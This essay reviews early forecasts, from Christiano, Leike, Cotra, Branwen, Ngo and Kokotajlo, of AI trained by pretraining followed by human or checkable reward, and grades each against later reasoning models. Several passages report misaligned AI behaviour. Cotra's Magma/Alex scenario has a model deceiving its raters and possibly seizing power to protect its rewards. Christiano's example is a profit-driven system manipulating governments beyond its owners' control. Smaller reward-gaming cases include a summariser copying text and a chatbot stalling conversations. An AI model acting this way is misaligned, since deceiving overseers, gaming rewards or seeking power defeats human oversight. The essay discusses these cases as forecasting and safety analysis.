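These researchers clearly believed that AI would become much more powerful, but it is less clear whether they were predicting how. Christiano and colleagues ended their 2017 paper with the hope that powerful reinforcement learning systems could be "applied in the service of complex human values rather than low-complexity goals". Here they assumed that powerful systems would exist and considered what those systems would be used for.

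DeepMind published the fullest statement of the research programme a year later. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed learning a reward model from the user's feedback and training an agent on it, so that the agent acts as the user intends. The proposal assumes that a machine can learn what people want accurately enough. It also assumes that judging an outcome is often easier than producing it, as with a proof or a research paper. If so, people can train agents to do things they couldn't do themselves.

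Leike and colleagues suggested recursive reward modelling for outcomes too hard for a person to judge unaided. In this method, an agent trained on a simpler task helps the person evaluate a harder one. To train an agent to write research papers, for example, they would first train another agent to review papers. The book summaries of 2021 were an early test of this general idea, since the model's summaries of passages let people judge summaries of chapters they had not read.

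Leike and colleagues listed the ability to "scale to agents with superhuman performance" as a requirement for a good alignment method. They were not forecasting how to build such agents. They wrote that one advantage of a separate reward model is that researchers can benefit from progress elsewhere by "plugging a more capable agent into our reward modeling setup". The capability would come from general advances in reinforcement learning, and the reward model would direct it. They also warned against treating the agenda as a plan guaranteed to work.

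Leike and colleagues barely mention pretraining, bringing it up in parentheses as one way to learn about human intentions from existing videos and prose and so need less feedback. Elsewhere they speculate that an agent with broad real-world skills might be easier to align, because it would already have concepts such as fairness and cooperation. This explains fairly well why 5,000 comparisons were enough for GPT-2 a year later, but they didn't say that the agent would learn those concepts by predicting text.

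OpenAI's 2019 work on GPT-2 had a similar purpose. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences*, a post announcing the results, called language a "necessary ingredient" for two proposed ways of supervising advanced AI. In amplification, a person answers a hard question with the help of AI systems that handle parts of it. In debate, two AI systems argue and a person judges who is right. An agent that can only play Atari can do neither, so the researchers needed a language model to test their safety ideas.

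Ziegler and colleagues also claimed a benefit for capability, calling human reward learning "important both from a capability and safety perspective". They repeated Ranzato and colleagues' point that imitation doesn't prepare a network for its own mistakes, and added that training on rewards such as ROUGE can make the writing worse. The point about imitation is a valid reason to expect reward training to follow pretraining, but it concerns better text, and they didn't suggest that reward training was the way to very capable AI.

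The closest thing to a forecast came in December 2021 from Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers had founded that year. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) described their aim of building a general text assistant that was "helpful, honest, and harmless". They noted that advanced models might learn from "a mixture of generative modeling, supervised learning, reinforcement learning, and other techniques". This would combine pretraining, in the form of generative modelling, with reinforcement learning. But they said only that it "may" happen, and raised it as a reason why prompting, their simplest method of steering a model, might stop working. They also listed supervised learning and "other techniques", so the statement deserves very little credit as a forecast.

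The researchers' work over several years is better evidence of their expectations than these sentences. Paul Christiano worked on the papers of 2017, 2019 and 2020 and on the book summaries, and suggested the WebGPT project with Beth Barnes. Dario Amodei worked on the same three papers and then on Anthropic's assistant, and Jan Leike worked on the 2017 paper, the 2018 agenda and the book summaries. They presumably returned to the method this often because they expected it to matter, though it may also have been the most practical way to study safety with the models available. Their repeated work suggests they had a moderate expectation that human reward would be useful for language models, but it is little evidence of whether they thought it would beat other routes to advanced AI. Because the same few people wrote most of the papers, a grader should also count them as one body of opinion,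 not half a dozen independent ones.

### Did they anticipate only chat assistants?

These researchers' ambitions went beyond chatbots. They started with robots, and Leike and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning could cover "essentially all economically valuable tasks that can be done on a computer", including software engineering, scientific research and running a business. Stiennon and colleagues thought the method would suit any task where people can compare results, such as translation, dialogue and music. A sceptic could still say that the work itself foresaw only ChatGPT, since the reasoning models that followed learned mostly from checkable rewards.

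The sceptic is right about much of the rest. The claim about human reward is fully supported from 2017, and the claim about order from 2019. The claim about breadth is partly supported in 2018, because Leike and colleagues imagined many tasks but usually a separate agent for each, although they allowed that the agents might share parameters. Askell and colleagues came nearer. They planned to collect comparisons from people who could ask one assistant for help with any text-based task, and to use the resulting preference models as a source of reward. But their paper appeared only weeks before OpenAI made InstructGPT a product, when breadth was much easier to guess.

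The researchers said little in favour of rewards that a program can check, and some of their evidence was against them. Wu and colleagues noted that a program can calculate the reward for a video game, but focused on the many useful tasks where only people can supply it. Stiennon and colleagues found that optimising ROUGE, a score computed by a program, led to worse summaries than optimising their reward model. Askell and colleagues trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to tell better outputs from worse ones. This worked much better than imitation when the training data ranked outputs by quality, but gave little benefit when the data only recorded pass or fail, as with unit tests for code.

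The work on ROUGE and on unit tests left open whether pass-or-fail signals were worth pursuing for language models, though a reader in 2021 could easily have concluded that they weren't. ROUGE is a poor stand-in for quality, whereas a unit test measures much of what a programmer cares about. Askell and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to predict the results of unit tests. They didn't reward a model for passing the tests, which developers of reasoning models later did.

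Leike and colleagues said that if judging is easier than doing, reward can teach a network to solve problems its trainers can't. But none of the researchers suggested that the reward stage would come to use a large part of the computing. The experiments on fooling the reward model were a good reason to expect that it wouldn't, as long as the reward came from people.

These papers also don't support the claim about consequences. Stiennon and colleagues warned that such methods would make the automation of many jobs more likely, but they gave no date or probability. Someone still had to argue that training on human reward across many kinds of work, which Ajeya Cotra would later call human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT), could lead to transformative AI.

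## Ajeya Cotra's forecasts, 2020 to 2022

In July 2022, Ajeya Cotra made the best-known case that training on human reward could lead to transformative AI (TAI). Two years earlier, she had described much of the same method in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), a draft report for Open Philanthropy, the foundation Karnofsky helped run. In it, she tried to estimate how much computing it would take to train a TAI and when somebody could afford it. Part 3 contains some of the most specific descriptions of the hybrid path from before 2022, but she offered them as examples and did not forecast that developers would take this path.

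Her report grew out of discussions with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who had helped develop RLHF and were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, although she wrote that the conclusions were her own. Her recipes are therefore only partly independent of the work at OpenAI.

### Why training methods mattered to the forecast

In May 2021 Cotra told Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, that she would call AI transformative if it made economic growth ten times faster. The world economy would then double every two and a half years instead of every 25. To keep the problem manageable, she estimated the cost of training a single model that would have this effect if people ran copies of it everywhere. Her formula was

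training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs in a "subjective second", the equivalent of one second of human thought. P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of training examples a network of that size needs, which she extrapolated from existing networks. H is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how long the model has to act before its trainers can tell whether it did well.

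Cotra worked through the example of a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumed a horizon of one hour, 10¹¹ operations per subjective second and about 3 billion parameters. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, this gives

10¹¹ × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

or about $200 million at her price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. If the trainers could judge the model's play after one minute instead of an hour, the cost would fall to less than $4 million.

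She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one subjective second to several years was plausible. For a model on the scale of the human brain, her median estimate was about 10³¹ FLOP with short horizons and 10³⁸ with long ones. Even the lower figure is about 30 million times the compute OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-3. A training method that gave a model useful feedback quickly could therefore bring transformative AI much closer, and she described several such methods.

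### Three recipes from 2020

The most complete recipe was for a system that handles customer service calls:

1. Train a language model on a large body of internet text until it writes sensible English in many contexts.
2. Fine-tune it to predict what human representatives said in transcripts of recorded calls.
3. Put it to work on live calls, with software that turns its text into speech and a person who can step in.
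4. Collect ratings of its service from supervisors or customers, train a reward model to predict them, and use reinforcement learning to raise the predicted rating.

Cotra expected the horizon to be short, probably well under the few minutes a customer call lasts. Much of the training would go into learning to write idiomatic English, where the horizon is close to one token, and the right reply often depends only on what the customer has just said.

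OpenAI trained InstructGPT this way a year and a half later, except for the live calls in step 3. Describing the method in July 2020 took only moderate foresight, though. Ziegler and colleagues had trained GPT-2 with a reward model the year before, and Stiennon and colleagues published a version with an imitation stage about two months after her report. Cotra extended the method from single writing tasks to a whole job, in which the model would keep learning from the people it served.

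Her second example was code. In 2020 several companies already sold or demonstrated language models that suggested what a programmer might type next. Cotra thought developers could improve these models with reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained on evidence such as whether the code ran without errors, whether it passed unit tests, how human reviewers rated it and what edits a collaborator suggested. She added that a version of the model might write some of the tests.

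This short passage comes close to the checkable reward claim. Askell and colleagues got weak results from unit tests at the end of 2021, which suggests that Cotra's idea was far from obvious. In her version, the program's result reaches the network through a reward model, together with human opinions, whereas DeepSeek later used such results directly. She also did not suggest that the model should reason in words before writing the code.

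Cotra did discuss reasoning in words a few pages later. She wrote that people often think through complex decisions explicitly, and could explain them as a series of short steps. Her example was an owner who sells a company because the offer is good, thinks the offer is good because the company is worth less than the offer, and thinks it is worth less because it would struggle to find more users. She proposed training a model to carry out single steps, and combining many of them in a long chain of deduction or a large search. The trainers would then teach the model to give the result of the whole process directly. She compared this to expert iteration and to a similar scheme of Christiano's.

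The aim was to let a model learn long tasks from short ones, which has a lot in common with reasoning models, but the training differs. DeepSeek let R1-Zero learn to reason on its own, while Cotra would have trained the steps first. She also treated the chain as a way to produce training data that would eventually let the model do without it, whereas a reasoning model still writes out its chain when people use it. Her report therefore includes both parts of the checkable reward claim, but she didn't combine them.

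Cotra also gave a reason to use human reward beyond improving a model's writing. She argued that a person who understands the long-term results of an action can reward a model for it at once. Small children mostly want immediate approval, and adults can similarly give it for homework and tooth-brushing, whose benefits come years later. She thought a reward model might need far fewer parameters than the network it helps train, so a modest number of judgements would improve that network a lot. OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train the 175-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT.

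### The long training run she had in mind

Cotra used the customer service and code recipes to argue that models with short horizons could do a lot of ordinary work. She guessed they could automate more than 5% of the work people do, or make it much more efficient. This would fall far short of making the economy grow ten times faster.

She argued that this would probably require a single model to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Gradient descent is much less efficient. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of human reading and was still less useful than a person in almost every job that depends on language. She therefore expected that meta-learning would be needed, in which training produces a network with its own, faster way of learning. Natural selection probably gave animals this ability over generations that lasted months or years, so training a model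 to have it might require an equally long horizon.

The method that Cotra called "particularly salient" for training such a model bears little resemblance to the hybrid path. Developers would place many copies of an agent in rich simulated worlds, where they would compete and cooperate for reward over episodes lasting several subjective years. Developers would use reinforcement learning, evolutionary methods or both to favour the copies that collected the most reward, hoping to start an arms race in intelligence like the one that may have shaped our ancestors. OpenAI had done something similar on a very small scale, with agents that learned to play hide-and-seek. Cotra's agents would have to run much faster than real time, so people could take part in only a tiny fraction of their experience. She didn't say that the agents would start from a network pretrained on text.

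She mentioned an alternative without competition, in which a model could practise the same kinds of work as in her short recipes, such as writing code or text, but receive feedback much less often. It might spend several subjective years trying to prove a theorem or write a novel before a person judged the result. This alternative is closer to what she described in 2022.

She also listed ways to avoid most of the long training. Developers could choose valuable work that naturally takes hours or days, rely on skills learned in short tasks to carry over to longer ones, and handle the rest with human feedback, demonstrations and combining short reasoning steps. The 2020 report comes closest here to presenting the hybrid path as a route to transformative AI. She thought such methods were more likely to bring horizons down to a few minutes by 2030 or 2040 than in 2020, because developers would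 need to build up a lot of infrastructure and experience.

### How large would the reward stage be?

The report also considers how training compute would divide between short tasks and long ones, which bears on whether Cotra foresaw large-scale reinforcement learning. On one of three views she had heard, predicting what comes next would take nearly all the compute, because it teaches the model concepts that it can apply to other skills with very little fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning would then remain small, as it did in InstructGPT.

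On another view, perhaps 1% or 10% of the training data would have to consist of very long tasks, which would use almost all of the compute. If 1% of the examples each last a subjective year, or about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, the average horizon is at least 300,000 seconds. If the other 99% last about one second each, they would use only about three millionths of the compute. The long tasks would presumably involve mostly reinforcement learning, which would then use vastly more compute than pretraining.

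The third view was that the shortest tasks would need a fixed share of the data, and each longer group would need the same share of what was left. Her spreadsheet gives an effective horizon of 15 minutes if that share is 0.8, and 4.4 years if it is 0.2. Cotra leaned towards the second view when she began but ended up very uncertain, so she considered a very large reinforcement learning stage without forecasting one.

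Cotra gave 20% to the amount of compute that short horizons would require, 30% to the amount for medium horizons and 15% to the amount for long horizons, and divided most of the rest among estimates based on the genome, a human lifetime and evolution. The 20% applies to an amount of compute that several training methods could use, so it isn't her probability for the hybrid path. She never gave a probability for the method itself, which the logarithmic rule requires.

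### The essays of 2021

Cotra's March 2021 essay "The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models" proposed research on pretrained models that have abilities they don't reliably use. GPT-3, for example, was trained on a great deal of medical text but didn't reliably give the best advice it could. She suggested training such models with human demonstrations and feedback, even when the model could outperform the people giving the feedback. To test whether this worked, she proposed "sandwiching", in which a less expert group would train the model and a more expert group would check its answers.

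This further supports the claims about order and human reward, and it made the same recipe the basis of a research programme. It adds no evidence about checkable reward, which she deliberately left out. She wrote that if researchers could make a model superhuman at a task without any human feedback or demonstrations, the task was probably too clear-cut to be interesting. She was choosing useful problems for safety research, so her decision to exclude such tasks is weak evidence about what she expected companies to do.

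Her other essay from that year, "Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning", is about whether people could trust the motives of a powerful trained model. It compares humanity to an eight-year-old who has inherited a fortune and must hire an adult to manage it. The essay helped prepare the argument she made in 2022, but it doesn't forecast how developers would train such a model.

### Human feedback on diverse tasks

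On 18 July 2022 Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, described the whole path in one place. She introduced HFDT as the most straightforward way she could imagine to build transformative AI with very little new technique. In her story, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex to do scientific research. Alex works at an ordinary computer, where it sees the screen and chooses keystrokes. The training has three stages:

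1. Alex learns to predict what comes next in many kinds of data, such as text and video.
2. It learns to imitate what people do at a computer, perhaps from recordings of the screens and keyboards of Magma's employees.
3. Reinforcement learning trains it on a wide range of difficult tasks, in an order that Magma's engineers choose to prepare it for new problems.

The first two stages ensure that Alex starts the third acting roughly like a person rather than pressing keys at random. For the third, Cotra suggested hard mathematics problems, games, software, questions from people and business advice. People would judge much of the work, and would also use automated measures such as a game score or a program's speed. She expected developers to combine both kinds of reward, but thought human feedback would be especially important.

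Cotra emphasized human feedback partly because her essay was meant to show that a company that trained Alex this way, and took only the obvious precautions, would probably lose control of it. Alex would learn to do whatever earned a high rating, including deceiving the people who gave the ratings, and might eventually seize power to protect its rewards. Many researchers already thought purely automated rewards were dangerous but were optimistic about rewards from humans, so she focused on those.

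She argued that HFDT needed no technical breakthrough. It combined methods that developers already used, and differed from existing practice only in the difficulty and variety of the tasks, the amount and quality of the data, and the size and design of the network. She wrote that a team with enough computing and money could try it "right away", although it would be a huge project. This is a good reason to expect companies to try it, but the essay assumed that HFDT would succeed on a much larger scale, which she considered plausible but didn't defend.

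### What she did and did not predict

Cotra called the scenario "not my mainline picture" of how transformative AI would arrive. She expected slower progress, more specialised models that divided the work, and large models that kept learning for years from the experience of earlier versions in use. She thought there was more than a 5% chance of transformative AI within ten years by any method, not just HFDT, and that the sooner it came, the more likely developers were to build it roughly as the scenario described.

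Her disclaimer applied mostly to the simplified story. She doubted that one company would train one model from scratch in a single enormous run, then release it into a world that earlier AI had barely changed. She had fewer doubts about the three stages, which she considered "a salient guess" for how developers would train transformative AI if it came within a few years. In her mainline picture, she correctly expected developers to reuse earlier models, as Nvidia and Microsoft did for their reasoning models. She also expected more specialisation, which has been less accurate so far, since one general model now usually handles conversation, mathematics and programming.

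HFDT's date is a bigger problem. The essay is the best-known early statement of the hybrid path as a route to transformative AI, but Cotra published it more than six months after the 1 January 2022 cut-off, and after InstructGPT. It therefore counts as foresight only where it describes something OpenAI hadn't yet done. The 2020 report was early enough for all its claims to count, but it is less complete.

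| Claim | 2020 report | 2022 essay |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Met by the customer service recipe | Met, but InstructGPT already worked this way |
| Human reward | Met by the same recipe | Met, but again existing practice |
| Checkable reward | Partly met: program tests and reasoning in words appear separately | Partly met: automated reward, but no written reasoning before the answer |
| Breadth | Partly met: many jobs, but mostly a separate model for each | Met, with a far wider range of tasks than InstructGPT |
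| Scale | Not met: she considered a large reward stage but was undecided | Partly met: reward teaches new abilities, but she gave no share of compute |
| Consequence | Dated forecast of transformative AI, not tied to this method | More than 5% within ten years by any method; success of HFDT assumed |

Cotra's 2022 mark for scale could reasonably be higher. She expected reinforcement learning to teach Alex long-range planning and unexpected solutions, which goes well beyond improving its conduct. A grader could infer that she thought this would require a lot of compute, and would probably be right, but the claim requires her to have said so.

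Cotra told Filan that Open Philanthropy had suspected at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, and that her report offered a plausible story for its arrival within 10 to 20 years. Her median date in 2020 was about 2050. In August 2022, two weeks after the HFDT essay, she published an update moving it to about 2040.

### Objections from readers

The strongest objection to HFDT as a forecast came from a doctoral student in machine learning at Cambridge, who put the chance that it would lead to AI capable of all of scientific research at "approximately 0". The student pointed out that RLHF had worked in narrow settings with short tasks and frequent, accurate feedback, and that performance fell quickly when feedback became scarce. In research, rewards are rare, projects are long and people often can't tell whether an idea is good. Most academics the student had spoken to also expected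 AGI to need several more breakthroughs.

A reader who worked at OpenAI replied that they had never met a machine learning researcher with this view, but admitted that their colleagues were not a random sample. Another reader thought mathematics might avoid the problem, because checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. Two years later, o1 confirmed that this comment was a good guide to where progress would come from, even though a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it receives any reward. The student's objection is still persuasive for research whose quality no program can measure.

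One commenter on Cotra's essay thought Magma would find it easier to train Alex to care about quick results, so Alex would have little interest in long-term plans. Cotra replied that Magma could give a provisional reward immediately and correct it later, as the effects of Alex's work became clear. She expected companies to do this because it would make their models better at planning.

Another exchange concerned whether Alex would come to want reward. A reader using the name TurnTrout argued that reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it, but that this doesn't mean the model will value reward for its own sake. Cotra replied that her claim was about behaviour, and that a model that worked out how to get the most reward would score better in training than one that was simply honest, whatever it wanted. The dispute matters a great deal for her conclusion about takeover, but it has little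 bearing on whether she foresaw the training method.

When asked why people concerned with safety had worked on human feedback, Cotra said they had considered it better than automated rewards for winning games or proving theorems. They had hoped to move AI companies away from such "automated and easy rewards". The later success of reasoning models went against that hope, so it is unsurprising that this group didn't forecast that success more clearly.

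### Her view in 2023

In late March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, Cotra discussed her forecasts with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours Podcast. Wiblin recalled that in 2020 she had given a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2036, though her median at the time was much later. She said she had written the report for sceptical reviewers who wondered whether such a change was plausible within a few decades, so she had made a somewhat conservative case for a "kind of dumb" method of training with huge amounts of computing. She had since moved towards earlier dates, as had almost everyone else.

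The question about horizons was still open. GPT-4 and similar models were better than most students at short examination questions but often failed at long sequences of easy steps. Cotra's example was signing up for a web service, which might take 20 actions such as clicking in the right place. Someone who gets each action right 99.99% of the time completes all 20 in 99.8% of attempts, while a model that gets each one right 90% of the time does so in 12%.

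If developers found a way to combine short tasks reliably, she thought, transformative AI could be a few years away. If not, it might take 15 years or more, and there was a smaller chance that the whole approach would stall. She saw some evidence that they would succeed, mainly because so many people were now trying. The methods she mentioned, linking several uses of a model together and telling it to think step by step, leave the network's parameters unchanged. OpenAI's o1, eighteen months later, relied on changing them, which was closer to her 2020 idea of training a model on short steps of verbal reasoning.

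## Other published forecasts, 2016 to 2021

Between 2016 and 2021, Paul Christiano, Gwern Branwen, Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo also published on how powerful AI systems might learn. People now cite all four as having foreseen today's method, but their texts differ greatly in how much of it they describe. Christiano expected large-scale reinforcement learning but hardly mentioned pretraining, while Branwen's best-known essay is mostly about pretraining. Kokotajlo, who wrote last, when the method was easiest to foresee, described both stages in the right order.

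### Christiano on prosaic AGI

Christiano posted an essay about "prosaic" AGI on 19 November 2016, seven months before he and his colleagues published their experiments with human preferences. By this he meant human-level AI built without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He wrote of a superhuman version that "it seems most likely that it will be trained by reinforcement learning", because pushing other methods past human performance would take new ideas. He put the chance that anyone would build prosaic AGI at more than 10%. If it was possible, he saw a "significant chance" of broadly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years, or between 2026 and 2036.

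Christiano worried that the reward would be too simple. He imagined a company run by a powerful reinforcement learning system whose reward is profit. It might make and sell goods more cheaply than any human firm, but it might also manipulate governments, and once it was powerful enough its owners couldn't control it. He wrote that nobody knew how to make reinforcement learning carry out human wishes "rather than to optimize some concrete and easily-calculated reward signal". He therefore thought that developers already knew how to use rewards a program can calculate. This fits the reasoning models of 2024 better than much of what he and his colleagues later wrote about human judgements, although profit is a very different reward from a checked answer at the end of a page of reasoning.

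In the 2016 essay, Christiano forecast large-scale reinforcement learning but not a pretraining stage. The essay doesn't mention language models or say that the system would first learn to predict anything. He later did much to develop RLHF, which makes it easy to read that work into the essay.

Christiano came closer to describing pretraining in an undated post from about the same period, preserved on Arbital as *Unsupervised learning and AI control*. Many AI researchers had told him that future systems would pick up human concepts through unsupervised learning, so people could give them instructions in ordinary language. He called this "a very reasonable hypothesis" but wasn't persuaded that it was much more likely than not. He advised safety researchers to plan for systems that learn from feedback on specific tasks. One reason he gave was that some strategies use unsupervised learning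 "to build useful representations" and then get useful behaviour from them "by supervised fine-tuning".

That clause describes the first two stages of InstructGPT, with imitation in place of reward. It is one example in a list, and Christiano added that he was giving advice about research, "not a strong prediction about the future of machine learning". The post also uses "reinforcement" so broadly that it includes supervised learning, so it would be wrong to quote its remarks about reinforcement learning as a forecast of the second stage. (In the essay on prosaic AGI he contrasts reinforcement learning with other methods, so the narrower meaning fits there.)

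The researchers whose views on concepts Christiano doubted turned out to be mostly right. Pretrained language models learned enough about cheerfulness that 5,000 human choices could teach GPT-2 to write cheerfully. But Christiano's warning about feedback was also sound. He expected that as a system trained on human labels to recognise which scenes contain people became more powerful, it would get better at reproducing the labels, including the ones people got wrong. OpenAI's 2019 summariser failed in this way when it learned to copy because the contractors rewarded copying.

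Another post from 2016, "Semi-supervised reinforcement learning", describes something narrower than the hybrid path its title suggests. An agent makes many attempts at a task, sees its reward for only a few, and has to learn from all of them. Christiano was interested in this because human judgements are expensive. One way to do it is to train a predictor on the attempts that have a reward and use it to estimate the reward for the others, which is roughly what a reward model does. But the unlabelled data here are the agent's own attempts, whereas a language model's pretraining data are texts that people wrote.

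Slides from a January talk by Christiano (2017) show how he meant to use feedback. An expert first trains a weak reinforcement learning agent by letting it imitate the expert, by rating it, or by having it infer what the expert wants. The expert and the agent then work together, taking longer over each decision, to make better decisions than the expert would alone. These decisions train the next agent, and the process repeats. This is like expert iteration with a person and an assistant in place of the search program. One slide sketches the plan as code beginning "from capabilities import RL", meaning that somebody else would supply the reinforcement learning. Christiano would work on the reward function, which he labelled the "key challenge". Leike and colleagues divided the work the same way a year later.

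### Branwen's music experiment and "The Scaling Hypothesis"

Branwen, usually known as Gwern, is a pseudonymous essayist who writes about statistics and machine learning on his website. When OpenAI released the code from its 2019 work on GPT-2, he tried it at home on two consumer graphics cards. He described the results in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, which covers work from November 2019 to January 2020.

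Branwen first argued for a reward stage. He called a network that has learned only to predict "a passive observer". It has never had to recover from its own mistakes, as Ranzato and colleagues had pointed out in 2015, and it imitates good and bad poems alike, so it writes average ones. The last point implies that a network trained by reward could write better than the texts it learned from. Nobody can write down a rule for good poetry, so Branwen concluded that the reward had to come from people's ratings, with a reward model to extend them to text nobody had rated.

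Branwen's attempt to make this work for folk tunes went badly. He used a version of GPT-2 that had learned to write music in ABC notation, which represents tunes as letters and symbols. At first every tune got a reward of −1. OpenAI's code gave that reward to any passage without a full stop near the beginning, to make sure the network wrote complete sentences, and tunes in ABC notation rarely have full stops. The network could learn nothing from identical rewards until Branwen removed the rule.

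Branwen then collected about 7,400 ratings over 23 rounds of training. In a blind test, the tunes from the reward-trained network won 93 of 210 comparisons with the originals, which is 44%, although he gives the figure as 46%. If the two sets were equally good, a result this low would occur about one time in 18, so the test gives no sign that the reward stage helped and slightly suggests that it did harm. He thought the most likely cause was too few ratings, since Ziegler and colleagues had needed up to 60,000 for their harder tasks.

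Branwen also doubted the reinforcement learning method. He proposed dropping the network that learns by reinforcement, keeping the reward model, and adjusting the text itself step by step to maximize the reward model's score. This system would have used pretraining and human judgements but no reinforcement learning. So although Branwen gave one of the better early explanations of why training on reward should follow training on prediction, he recommended against the method that developers later scaled up. His conclusion was reasonable on the evidence he had, and it helps show why few people in early 2020 would have bet on large-scale reinforcement learning for language models.

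A few months later, Branwen (2020) responded to GPT-3, which OpenAI had just announced, in his better-known essay, *The scaling hypothesis*, dated 28 May. The hypothesis is that intelligence comes from simple networks and learning algorithms applied to varied experience on a very large scale. GPT-3 had learned to do new tasks from a few examples, though nobody had designed it to. Its gains from size showed no sign of levelling off, and Branwen expected further scaling by a factor of 100 or even 1,000.

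People who credit this essay with foreseeing today's models are usually thinking of that forecast, which concerns pretraining. Two passages near the start of *The Scaling Hypothesis* are relevant to the rest of the method, large-scale reinforcement learning. Branwen predicts that "large unsupervised models will be vital components of future DL [deep learning] systems". He says they could be "plugged into" other systems to give those systems an immediate understanding of the world, people and language. He adds that the weakness of learning from raw data had held back reinforcement learning and robotics, which implies that a good pretrained model would help them. Branwen gives a reason for his forecast, but "plugged into" fits LeCun's separate modules as well as it fits a single network that learns first by prediction and then by reward.

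In the other passage, Branwen refers to LeCun's cake and writes that "it looks like the cake layers are finally rising". Branwen accepts LeCun's proportions there and does not suggest that the cherry would one day use as much compute as the cake.

Branwen wrote with great confidence about scale and gave no probabilities. He was right that much larger models would be much more capable, but wrong to think GPT-3 was unlikely to make many organisations change their research philosophy, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". Branwen keeps revising his essays, and the current text of this one links to *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, so a grader should check any sentence they rely on against an archived copy from before 2022.

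### Ngo on tasks and generalisation

Richard Ngo, who had worked on safety at DeepMind and later joined OpenAI, published "AGI safety from first principles" in September 2020. In the report, he tried to make the case for worrying about advanced AI without relying on older arguments. Early on, he contrasted two ways of building a system that can do many things.

In the task-based approach, developers train a system on each job they want it to do. In the generalisation-based approach, a system learns broad skills from one kind of training and then does new jobs with little or no practice at them. Ngo's main example of generalisation was GPT-2 and GPT-3, which had learned only to predict the next word but could do many other things with language. He also compared this approach to humans, whose ancestors evolved to survive in small groups but whose minds turned out to be good at mathematics and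 running companies.

Ngo thought the task-based approach could go a long way where there is plenty of data, as in driving, but wouldn't produce a good chief executive. A company's strategy takes years to succeed or fail, so a system couldn't practise the job millions of times and would have to bring skills from elsewhere. He took this as a reason to expect that practice on the job would not be the main source of ability. Cotra had treated the same difficulty two months earlier as a question of time horizons.

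Ngo's contrast is sometimes read as a forecast of pretraining followed by fine-tuning, but it supports only the first half. He gave a reason why broad training should come first, and he correctly picked GPT-3 as an example when many researchers still dismissed it. But the contrast doesn't include a second stage in which the same network learns from reward, a date, or a probability.

The distinction has also become less sharp than Ngo made it. Reasoning models get their general knowledge from pretraining, which is the generalisation-based approach, and then practise on enormous numbers of mathematics and programming problems, which is very close to the task-based approach. Ngo's question about how far skills learned this way carry over to work that no program can check, such as a chief executive's, applies to these models too.

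### Kokotajlo's scenario

The most specific of the four texts is *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), published on 6 August. Daniel Kokotajlo was then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He wrote a history of AI in 2022, assumed that it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and so on. He tried to make it as realistic as he could, and claimed to know of no alternative that was both as detailed and clearly more plausible. He also wrote that he fully expected the real world to "diverge quickly" from it. He gave no probabilities, so a grader can judge his statements but can't score them in bits.

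The story uses one unusual term. A "bureaucracy" is an arrangement in which a program calls a language model many times, gives each call part of a job, and passes the results from one to the next. People now call such arrangements agent frameworks or scaffolding. The statements about training, chatbots and agents are these:

| Year | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies fine-tune models of about GPT-3's size to answer questions correctly or to chat. The chatbots are fun but erratic. | OpenAI released InstructGPT in January and ChatGPT in November. |
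| 2024 | Companies fine-tune existing models instead of training bigger ones. Models write notes to themselves as they work, but they wander off and produce nonsense. | OpenAI released o1 in September, after reinforcement learning had made long written reasoning useful. |
| 2025 | Developers build a pretrained model into a larger system and train the whole by reinforcement learning. It plays the board game Diplomacy as well as experts. | Developers trained models by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and web research. Meta's Cicero had played Diplomacy well in 2022. |
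| 2026 | Bigger models train on more and more games. The same technology makes AI assistants useful for serious work. | Assistants became useful for serious work, but games were not the main training ground. |

The important entry is for 2025, when an AI system learns to play Diplomacy. In this game, seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time, so a good player has to be persuasive and plan. In the scenario, a developer will take "a giant pre-trained multimodal transformer" (a network that has learned from images and perhaps sound as well as text), put it inside a bureaucracy, and then "fine-tune the whole system via RL to get good at tasks". The system plays many people as well as copies of itself, so that it doesn't learn tricks that work only on other machines. A year later, developers have extended the training to many games, and the result combines the knowledge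 of a pretrained model with the ability of game-playing systems to pursue a goal.

This states the order claim plainly and gives a year for it. In the forecast, reinforcement learning also gives the system abilities it lacked before, which nobody could claim for the reward stage of any language model published in 2021. The entry for the same year adds that developers have lost interest in model size and are excited about "making them run longer, in bureaucracies of various designs, before giving their answers". If "bureaucracies" is replaced with "long written reasoning", that is a fair description of the industry after o1.

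The scenario is less clear about where reward comes from. A program can work out who won a game of Diplomacy, so the reward is checkable, and the system uses words in arriving at its moves. But the words are mostly negotiation, and Kokotajlo didn't say that the reward would teach the system to reason better in writing. In his scenario, models try to reason in writing in 2024 and fail, and reinforcement learning on games follows in 2025, but he didn't explicitly connect the two.

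Human judgement appears in his forecast mostly as a commercial pressure. By 2026 his chatbots talk about their feelings in whatever way "gets positively reinforced", and when one of them offends people, its maker "fiddles with the reward function and training data" until the complaints stop. He also expected rewards to go wrong in simple ways. In his 2024, a company rewards a chatbot for the average length of its conversations, and it learns to stall. He does not describe the reward models that OpenAI was already using, but he gives a good account of what the reward would be for.

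Kokotajlo estimated that the largest training run up to the end of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 160 times as much as GPT-3, and predicted that companies would then spend their money on fine-tuning. He did not say how compute would divide between the two stages.

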